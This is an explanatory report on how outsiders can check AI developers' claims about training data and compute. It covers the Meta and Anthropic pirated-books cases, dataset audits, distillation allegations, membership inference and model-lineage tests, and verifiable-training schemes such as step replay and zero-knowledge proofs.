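Anthropic trained various models on subsets of all three pirated collections. In his account of the facts, Alsup doesn't identify which released versions of Claude, if any, were among those models. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the data mixes for different models, but took it back in April 2025 and did not put it in the court record. Alsup held such gaps against the company. He was ruling before a trial and also had to draw inferences in the authors' favour, so his order is less conclusive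 than a jury's findings would have been.

Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Chhabria disagreed with Alsup's separate treatment of the initial downloads, according to *how kadrey seeks to become bartz ii* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The judges' disagreement is about the law and does not weaken the evidence that both companies downloaded the books.

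Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It covers far fewer books than the seven million copies downloaded, partly because the pirate libraries contained many duplicates. The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

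The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had trained its Claude chatbot on pirated copies. Alsup's order supports the slightly narrower claim that Anthropic trained language models on pirated copies. The settlement ended the case before a trial that might have made the spreadsheet public.

| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | Books3, LibGen, Anna's Archive | Books3, LibGen, Pirate Library Mirror |
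| Used in training | Books3 in Llama 1 and 2; other downloaded books in later Llama datasets | Portions of all three collections |
| Disputed or not established | Whether Meta uploaded the authors' books; how it got Books3; which models used LibGen and Anna's Archive | Which released versions of Claude, if any, used the pirated copies |

### What "publicly available" means

"Publicly available" can mean that anyone is able to obtain the data, that its owner chose to publish it, or that anyone may legally reuse it. Pirate libraries are publicly available only in the sense that anyone can download from them. Developers rarely explain which meaning they intend.

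Meta's statement about Llama 1 was therefore literally true, and a specialist who recognised the name Books3 could have worked out that the training data included pirated books. The paper's claim that its data was "compatible with open sourcing" is harder to defend, because nobody had permission to redistribute those books. The Llama 2 statement was vague, since it covered the same collection without naming it. If Meta used LibGen for Llama 3, its statement about that model was also literally true but more misleading, because by then Meta had tried to license books and turned to pirated copies instead.

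The wording misled some readers, or at least gave them no reason for suspicion. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) repeated as fact that Llama used only publicly available data, "making it compatible with open-sourcing". *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, paraphrased Meta's description of Llama 3.3's data as "public internet data". Most people would take that phrase to mean web pages, not millions of copyrighted books.

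Anthropic's Claude 3 card can't be shown to be false, because the public record doesn't connect the pirated books to that model. If Anthropic did use them, the card left out a source that its staff knew to be legally risky. The public evidence doesn't show in either case that the people who wrote the model cards chose the phrase to hide anything. The messages and testimony show what some employees knew about the books, but not what those writers knew.

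Anthropic still describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as including "publicly available information from the internet". Its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), adds some detail, stating that some of the data comes from "acquired physical texts". This probably refers to the scanned books in Alsup's order, but few people who haven't read the order would guess that. Anthropic's *model training notice* adds that third-party datasets may include material that others have "gathered and made openly available". That could describe a university's text archive or a pirate library, so an author learns very little from it.

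Developers could avoid the problem by stating each source, how they obtained it and why they believe they may use it. Even then, a claim to have used no copyrighted data would be hard to verify, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out. That paper considers it more effective to let creators check whether their own work is in a dataset. The Anthropic settlement has produced a website where authors can look up their books, but it lists the works covered by the settlement, not any model's training data.

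### Errors inherited from datasets

A problem in one dataset can spread to many models. Books3, which was copied from a private pirate site, became part of The Pile and through it was used to train Llama and BloombergGPT, a model for finance. A small team that accurately reported using The Pile might not have known that it included pirated books.

Older audits found that even the creators of large web datasets did not know everything in them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl that Google had made for training language models. It found unexpectedly large amounts of text from patents and US military websites, as well as machine-translated text and questions from tests used to evaluate models. It also found that a filter meant to remove offensive pages had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.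 C4 later supplied 15% of the first Llama's training mix, so Llama's documentation could name the dataset correctly without giving readers a good idea of its contents.

Language labels were even less reliable. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers who knew the languages to read samples from 205 single-language collections in five large public datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, many others had fewer than half acceptable sentences, and some were labeled as the wrong language. The worst problems were in less common languages, where a developer is least likely to employ someone who could notice them. A developer that copies these labels into a model card may claim support for a language that barely appears in its training data.

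Licence labels on datasets are also often missing or wrong. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and other AI researchers and lawyers traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and compared the licences there with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the labels they did give were wrong more than half the time. Many labels made a dataset look freer to use than its creator had intended. A company could therefore check the listed licence of every dataset it downloaded and still break the terms of many.

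Those three studies describe datasets as they were several years ago, and some labels have since improved. Newer audits have found other problems. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the Initiative's work to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. In these cases, a label can correctly state the terms the dataset's creator wrote without reliably showing what the original owners allow.

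Common Crawl also contains material that its users don't expect. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, cites Truffle Security's audit of the December 2024 archive. The audit found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. All were "publicly available", though their owners had presumably published them by mistake.

### Training on another model's outputs

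Distillation creates a different problem for data descriptions, because text written by a competitor's model can enter the training data by accident. When R1 went through peer review at *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not intentionally added such text in the final phase of pretraining.

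Accidental copying on that scale is plausible. If only 0.1% of V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens came from chatbots, that would be about 15 billion tokens, more than three times the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. So the amount of copied text doesn't show whether a developer copied it deliberately. A small, well-chosen set of answers can also affect a model's behaviour more than a larger amount of stray web text.

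Anthropic made a more specific allegation in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and information from other firms.

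These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. If the figures are accurate, the thousands of false accounts are good evidence that someone collected the answers on purpose, but they don't show what the companies did with the answers. A developer might use them to train a model, to grade its own model's work or only to compare the two models. 150,000 exchanges would equal about 19% of the 804,745 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, but a negligible share of the text it used for pretraining. An investigator would need to match Anthropic's logs with the accused company's training files to establish distillation.

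Developers can deliberately train on another model's answers without querying that model themselves. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on research into language-model security, the developers of the open model Vicuna trained it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. They disclosed the source, but another developer could use the same conversations and describe them, accurately, as publicly available data.

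Anthropic's disclosure about synthetic data gives little detail. Providers filling in the EU template are asked to name any models on the market that generated synthetic training data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic listed only types, such as "large language models", and added that some of the data came from unreleased Anthropic models. A reader can't tell whether a competitor's model generated any of the data. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since a company can use its own models or license someone else's.

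### Whose files become public

The court evidence comes from an unrepresentative group of developers, because authors tend to sue companies that have money and have left some sign of using their books. Meta left an unusually clear sign by naming Books3 in its first Llama paper. A developer that used the same books but reported only "web data" might have avoided a lawsuit, so the cases can make relatively open companies look worse than secretive ones.

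The two cases therefore can't show what share of developers used pirated books, only that some large, well-funded companies did. There are signs that other developers trained on some of the same works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models directly and concluded that DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models had been trained on at least parts of some books that are also in Books3. The tests don't show where the developers got the text, since the same book can be in a pirate library, on a web page and in a licensed collection.

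Lawsuits also reveal only what is relevant to the dispute. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* and *Bartz* sued over the use of their books, so the orders contain far more about LibGen than about user data, synthetic text or languages. Nothing in the orders confirms that the rest of either company's description was accurate.

Courts can also limit what plaintiffs learn about training data. Publishers suing Meta tried to make OpenAI and Anthropic reveal how they had torrented shadow libraries, hoping to undermine Meta's argument that uploading was unavoidable when downloading. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a magistrate judge refused. *Chasing Shadows* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4's data as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources", and the Meta case will not show what OpenAI meant by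 "publicly-available data sources".

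## What can outsiders learn from the released model itself?

If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), outsiders can measure the model's size exactly and often test whether the developer built it from another model. They can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data, but they can't recover the full list of sources, the number of training tokens or the GPU-hours used.

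### What the files contain

A downloadable model normally comes with a configuration file that lists its layers and their sizes. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-V3's file to check the model's total parameter count, and the file also helps check the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses per token. Each token goes to only eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and the experts it uses account for about 20 billion of the 37 billion across all layers. Anyone can count the remaining parameters in the same way. DeepSeek wrote the configuration file too, but the model would not load if the sizes in it were wrong.

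The weights contain no similar record of the training data. Further training changes the existing numbers without adding new ones, so a model trained on 5 trillion tokens and one trained on 15 trillion can have files of the same size.

### Was a particular text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given text. It usually relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training data, but it is also low on simple or formulaic prose the model has never seen. A tester therefore needs to know what loss to expect if the text was not in the training data.

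Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, worked this out by brute force. They trained more than 4,000 small models on random halves of collections of web pages from C4, the filtered copy of Common Crawl. For each test they used 128 of these as reference models. Roughly half had trained on any given page and half had not, which gave two ranges of loss to compare with the loss of the model under test:

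score = likelihood of the observed loss if the page was in the data ÷ likelihood if it was not

The tester then has to decide how high a score counts as a match, and any useful threshold produces some false positives. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of unseen text, a publisher that tests 10,000 articles should expect about 100 matches even if the developer used none of them. Readers therefore need the false-positive rate to interpret a publisher's claim that it found 100 of its articles.

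Researchers often summarise a test's performance as its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues got between 0.547 and 0.699 for models of 10 million to one billion parameters trained on each page once. Repetition made detection easier. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Meta trained the first Llama on its books about twice, so those books should have been easier to detect than text it used once.

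These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. A commercial model would also be harder for an outsider to test, because training even one comparable reference model would cost too much. Cheaper tests use only the model being tested, but Hayes and colleagues report that these often barely beat guessing under controlled conditions.

Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for tests that take little compute, but many of them used a flawed comparison. They used texts from before the model's training cutoff as the training data and newer texts as the unseen data. A model trained in 2023 will assign a low probability to a 2024 news article partly because the article mentions new people and events. The tests may therefore have separated old text from new text, whether or not the model had trained on the old text.

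Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and two colleagues raised a broader objection in a 2024 paper titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, 2025). To measure the false-positive rate, a tester needs texts that resemble the suspected ones in every relevant way but were definitely absent from training. A novelist can't produce a second novel that is equally famous and equally quoted online but that the developer never used, and can't retrain the model without the first book. Hayes and colleagues had a clean comparison only because they had trained the models themselves. For a commercial model, membership inference can suggest which texts to investigate, but it is weak proof that the developer trained on them.

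### Copied passages and planted markers

Verbatim extraction gives much stronger evidence. A researcher gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 50-token continuation about once in 200 attempts. At 0.3 per token, the odds are about 1 in 10^26. An exact copy of a long, distinctive passage is therefore very hard to explain unless the passage was in the training data. As the Books3 tests showed, researchers still can't tell from the copy where the developer got the text.

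Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models can reproduce only some of their training data. Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, can't reliably identify the texts that extraction misses. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference detected it.

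Website owners can test whether a model was trained on their text by planting a marker in it. An owner could generate 1,000 random codes, pick one at random and publish only that one. A model that wasn't trained on the published code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all 999 others. The unused codes provide a clean comparison, which ordinary text such as a novel lacks. However, the owner has to plant the marker before training, the developer's filters may remove random-looking text, and the model may not memorize a code that appeared only once in its training data.

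Developers can plant markers in their models to catch people who copy them. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025) describes training a model to answer one random code with another, such as "586a99". A model choosing at random among the 16 possible characters would get all six right about once in 17 million attempts. Zhang credits a similar test with exposing Llama3-V, a project that had copied the Chinese model MiniCPM. The prompts in that test were rare ancient inscriptions, and the answers were their modern equivalents. Outsiders still have to trust the owner's account of what it planted and when, unless the owner gave someone a dated copy beforehand.

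### Was one model built from another?

Developers often build on an existing model, called the parent, to save money. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has a field for naming the parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

Tests of whether one model descends from another work because training starts from random weights. Two models trained from separate random starts should have no detailed correspondence between their weights, even if they were trained on the same text. Zhang checked this with four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. The test linked the models that shared a starting point and found no link between models that shared only a dataset. A match therefore shows that two models' weights have a common origin, though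 in principle that origin could be the same random start rather than a trained model that was copied.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate how likely two independent models are to be as similar as the pair being tested. The researchers simulated alternative versions of each model that would be equally plausible if the two were independent, then compared the real pair with the simulated pairs. If the models were independent, the real pair would be more similar than all of 99 simulated pairs only 1% of the time. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. This test depends on assumptions about how developers designed and trained the models. The researchers also proposed a second test for cases where someone has changed a model's design or tried to disguise the copying.

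Newer tools can quickly check whether one model was derived from another. One built by Bin Adil and Aamir samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. They tested it on 15 models whose origins the developers had documented, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true parents and reported no false matches among the 107 other pairs. That is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-nine chance of making no errors on those 107. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, so even a small error rate could produce thousands of false matches.

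The same tool can analyse merges, in which a developer combines the weights of several models. For one merged model, it estimated each original model's share to within 0.011 of the published figure. It can't detect distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, because the new model has its own weights.

For a closed model, outsiders can compare only behaviour, such as how it answers a fixed set of questions. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence that one model was derived from another, because separate developers train on much of the same text. Even similar internal activity can mislead. Zhang applied REEF, which compares how two models process the same input, to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are unrelated, but some of their early layers had similarity scores above 0.8.

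### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known dispute over whether one model was built from another concerns Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released in 2025. In July of that year, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying a conventional model's weights into a larger model with many experts, then training the larger model further. Press reports described the accusation as anonymous, but the group's paper lists six authors.

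Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the numbers in each attention table varied, plotted the result layer by layer, and correlated the curves of different models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. An earlier Qwen model and a model acknowledged to be upcycled from it also had similar curves.

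This evidence was suggestive but limited. Each curve reduces the millions of numbers in a layer to one, and 0.927 was less exceptional than it first appeared because some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

A day after the accusation, Huawei's research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had licensed and labelled it properly. This reuse could explain one piece of HonestAGI's evidence, an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, which zhangxinyue (2025) describes on the news site TMTPost. Reusing code is common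 and doesn't imply reusing weights.

In a later, more detailed test, Zhang compared the lists of 5,120 numbers that Pangu and Qwen each store for every token. Using the 101,486 tokens the models had in common, Zhang calculated the rotation that best aligned one model's lists with the other's. This rotation should look random if the models are unrelated, but do little more than reorder the numbers if one model came from the other. Zhang then scored how close the rotation was to a pure reordering, with a maximum of 5,120. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, while under Zhang's formula chance could explain a score of up to about 280.

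Zhang put the probability of such a match by chance at 10^-3,222,373, but the exact exponent means little because, as Zhang acknowledges, rounding errors could change it greatly. The match scored 75% of the maximum. Zhang's published figures imply a score of about 71% for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are known to be related. Zhang found no significant match between models known to be unrelated.

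The test can't show which model came first, but Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. The test result and the timing together are strong evidence against Huawei's statement that it trained Pangu from scratch, and shared code would not explain the test result. This evidence doesn't contradict Huawei's claim to have trained on 13 trillion tokens, since Huawei could have done so after copying Qwen's weights. It also doesn't support HonestAGI's allegation that the main contributors probably knew about the misconduct. If Huawei did start from Qwen, its own training compute is only part of the compute used to make the model.

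### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was based on. Users found references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor had not released Composer 2's weights, so outsiders could not have tested it the way Zhang tested Pangu.

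eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said the Kimi base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead gives Kimi's share as a quarter of the *pretraining*. In eWeek's version, all of Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the base model, while in The Decoder's, the additional pretraining alone took that much and reinforcement learning added more. Nobody can tell from the model which version is right. Cursor later published its training method, but DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the added training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

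### What a model calls itself

Users sometimes treat a model's answer to "Who are you?" as evidence of its origin, and the answer can be right. In February 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 appeared anonymously on a model-access service under the name Pony Alpha. Some users guessed that it was a version of Claude, but under certain prompts it identified itself as GLM, according to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face.

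Users later reported that the newer models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 had called themselves Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of both in July 2026. When given no instructions about identity, GLM 5.2 named itself correctly in all ten attempts, while Kimi K3 answered "Claude" in four out of ten. Three days later, Kimi K3 named itself correctly every time. The researchers took this as a sign that its developer had changed how it ran the model. A developer can also replace a competitor's name throughout its training data, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model was trained without the competitor's outputs.

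A model can give the wrong name without being a copy of another model, because the web text used in training contains many conversations with chatbots. Early models from many developers called themselves ChatGPT, which was then the main example of a chatbot in their training text. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, GLM-5.1 identifies itself correctly 95% of the time in simplified Chinese but only 26% in Korean. Claude has also claimed to be Qwen or DeepSeek, according to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, so Kimi calling itself Claude does not prove that it is a copy of Claude.

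Instructions from the company running a model can also determine which model it says it is. A survey of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, excluded another 25 because every available provider added hidden instructions. In the LessWrong tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted that it was Kimi all ten times it was told so.

Writing style is slightly better evidence of distillation than the name, but neither can establish it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of the LessWrong test responses. GLM 5.2 did so in 12%, and in 42% when told it was Claude. But GLM also started using "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, while Claude used it in 1%. The researchers concluded that GLM had learned a stereotype of Claude, which could have come from Claude's answers or from other people's text.

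### Which claims the tests can settle

The table applies these tests to the kinds of claim that developers make about a model with downloadable weights.

| Developer's claim | Can outsiders refute it? | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 30 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| We built it from model X | Often, if X's weights are public | Usually, if X's weights are public |
| We trained it from scratch | Yes, if they find the parent | No, because the parent may be private |
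| We did not use this book | Sometimes, by extracting long passages | No |
| These are all our data sources | Sometimes, by finding text that could only come from another source | Almost never |
| We used 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 million GPU-hours | Only if the figures are implausible | No |

Evidence of one unlisted source can show that a developer's list of data sources is incomplete, but confirming the list would require ruling out every other source. Testing whole collections helps a little. Suppose a test flags 5% of the documents a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't. If an outsider tests 1,000 books from a suspected library, the test should flag about 50 if the developer used them all and about 10 if it used none. If the developer used only a tenth of them, the test should flag about 14, which is hard to distinguish from the 10 expected if it used none.

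The outsider also has to guess which library the developer used and have a copy of it. They can't run the test on private data, such as users' conversations with a company's chatbot or an archive the company licensed from a publisher.

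## How can a training run leave evidence that others can check?

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about training tokens, chips and GPU-hours only if the developer keeps evidence during training. The developer can sign its records, let someone replay part of the run, attach mathematical proofs, or train on chips that log their own work. Replay has made the most practical progress. In 2026, researchers demonstrated a version that slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. Mathematical proofs take about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning steps they cover, and chips that log their own work are not yet ready to monitor a large training run.

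### Signed records

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one comma changes the whole fingerprint, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a secret file, and anyone who sees the file later can confirm that it hasn't changed.

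Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using fingerprints to tie a developer's claims to a particular model file. The developer would write and sign a list of claims that includes the model's fingerprint, so that nobody could pass the list off as describing another model. The claims about training would cover:

- the datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled from them
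- the training scripts and settings
- the supporting software
- the type of chip
- the start and end times, with a fingerprint of the training logs.

An organisation that downloads the model could then check the signature and claims automatically before using it.

Fingerprints also work for very large datasets. The developer fingerprints every document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. To show that a document belongs to a collection of a billion, the developer needs to reveal only that document and about 30 fingerprints totaling less than a kilobyte.

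A signature proves who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. If a developer signs a list of datasets that leaves out a pirate library, the signature will still be valid. The developer could also train on one dataset and sign the fingerprint of another.

Signed records are still useful because the developer can't quietly change its account later. Meta, for example, has to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that no longer exists. If it had signed a list of file fingerprints when it downloaded the data, the authors suing it could have compared the list with other copies of the same libraries.

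Calculating fingerprints takes little compute, and the larger burden is probably getting every team to keep complete records. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured either burden, since their position paper only sets out a plan for testing. Their list of training claims also omits the number of chips, the GPU-hours and the source of the money.

### Replaying a sample of steps

Training consists of many small steps, in each of which the model processes a batch of text and the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights. If the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and logs the data used between checkpoints, a verifier can load one checkpoint and rerun the steps that followed. The result should match the developer's next checkpoint, but it won't if the developer secretly used other data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes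 an early version of this method, called proof-of-learning.

Rerunning every step would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier picks steps at random. Suppose 1% of the recorded steps are false. Each replay then has a 99% chance of landing on an honest step, and the chance that 300 replays all do so is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. The table shows how that chance changes with the share of false steps.

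| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 300 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The length of the run hardly matters, provided it has many more steps than the verifier replays. In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying 300 steps would take about 0.3% of the original compute.

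Replay is more likely to find a large hidden source than a small one. Books made up 4.5% of the first Llama's training mix. If Meta had hidden them all in 4.5% of the steps, replaying 300 randomly chosen steps would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them. But if a developer puts one undeclared book into a single step out of 100,000, 300 replays have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

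The calculation assumes that the developer fixes its records before it learns which steps the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could repair only the records for those steps. The calculation also assumes that an honest rerun gives the same result, but AI chips add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. The verifier can allow small differences, which a cheating developer could exploit, or the developer can force the chips to use a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put the overhead of a fixed order at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips.

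A company with a cluster large enough to train a 405-billion-parameter model can store hundreds of copies of its weights without much difficulty. One copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 300 copies would need about 243 terabytes.

Protecting the developer's secrets is harder, because the verifier needs its weights, data and code to rerun anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also list an unsolved technical problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

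### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid handing over the checkpoints by running the replays on the developer's own machines during training. Their software does the following at each step:

1. It fingerprints the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state (the running totals that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight).
2. After the step, it fingerprints the new weights and optimiser state.
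3. It feeds the fingerprints and a one-time number tied to that run into a random draw. In the main tests, 1% of draws triggered an immediate replay.
4. It signs the result and links it to the previous entry, so that a later change to any entry would break the chain.

The developer can't cheat only on the steps that will escape a replay, because the draw depends on fingerprints the software has already recorded. It also can't keep restarting until it gets a lucky series of draws, because an abandoned run counts as a failure. The verifier can check the finished record on one core of an ordinary server processor, without repeating any training.

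Fingerprinting billions of weights in the usual way at every step would be slow. Liu and Sharma instead combine the weights into a much smaller set of numbers and fingerprint those. Someone could in principle alter the weights without changing these numbers, but only by altering many weights at once, and the other checks are more likely to catch that.

Tests of the system covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The overhead is lowest when chips have to wait for data from each other, because the software can do some of its copying during the wait. Nobody has tested the system on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, but if that model's training had also taken 19% longer, it would have needed about 530,000 more GPU-hours, or $1.06 million at DeepSeek's assumed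 price.

When the system replayed 1% of the training steps, it caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough text to corrupt a model. At that rate, a single false step has only a 1% chance of being replayed, but if a run contains 300 false steps, the system has a 95% chance of replaying at least one of them.

Outsiders can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data, because the software fingerprints every short passage. An author could calculate the fingerprints of passages from a book and look for them in the record. A benchmark's creators could do the same to confirm that a developer had not trained on the test questions. That would be much better evidence than a test of the finished model. But the passages have to match exactly, so this check could miss a paraphrase or a differently formatted copy.

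These answers are most reliable when the developer shares its training data. Liu and Sharma claim that if the developer releases only the weights, their system protects against the use of undeclared data, but not against the developer falsely saying it left a text out.

The system's main weakness is that the program signing the records runs on the developer's computers. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes a cryptographic proof that this program ran correctly. To save time, the practical version instead obfuscates the program, scrambling it so that the developer can't understand or alter it. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the developer can't copy, forge or modify the program. A company with full control of its machines and millions of dollars at stake might find a way to do so and then sign a false record. For now, the system is better suited to academic papers and small open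 models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's software or the maker of its chips, and can check the proof in seconds. The guarantee holds only if the proof's cryptography is secure.

The developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing fingerprints of them. It then rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations, which the proof software condenses into claims that certain long formulas are equal. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at only a limited number of points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the verifier tests them at a random point out of about 10^76, a false claim will almost certainly fail, so a few random tests can replace a check of every equation. Further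 cryptography keeps the private numbers hidden.

The largest published results for training cover LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additions to them. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single LoRA steps for six models, using one Nvidia A100 chip and one training example per step. The table gives their smallest and slowest cases.

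| | Llama 3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Producing the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that producing such a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For the 13-billion-parameter model, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days on one chip, even without the commitments. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the model used in that paper as not reported, so the speeds aren't comparable.

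Proofs are slow partly because they must account for every intermediate result. One step for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time. The proof software also uses exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate decimal arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing systems therefore prove a converted version of the calculation, not the one the chips would normally perform.

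Proving a whole pretraining run this way would be far too expensive to be practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a proof for DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run would cost about $2.8 trillion.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to proving how well a finished model performs, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof reveals nothing about training compute, but an auditor could use it to measure a closed model's loss for a membership inference test.

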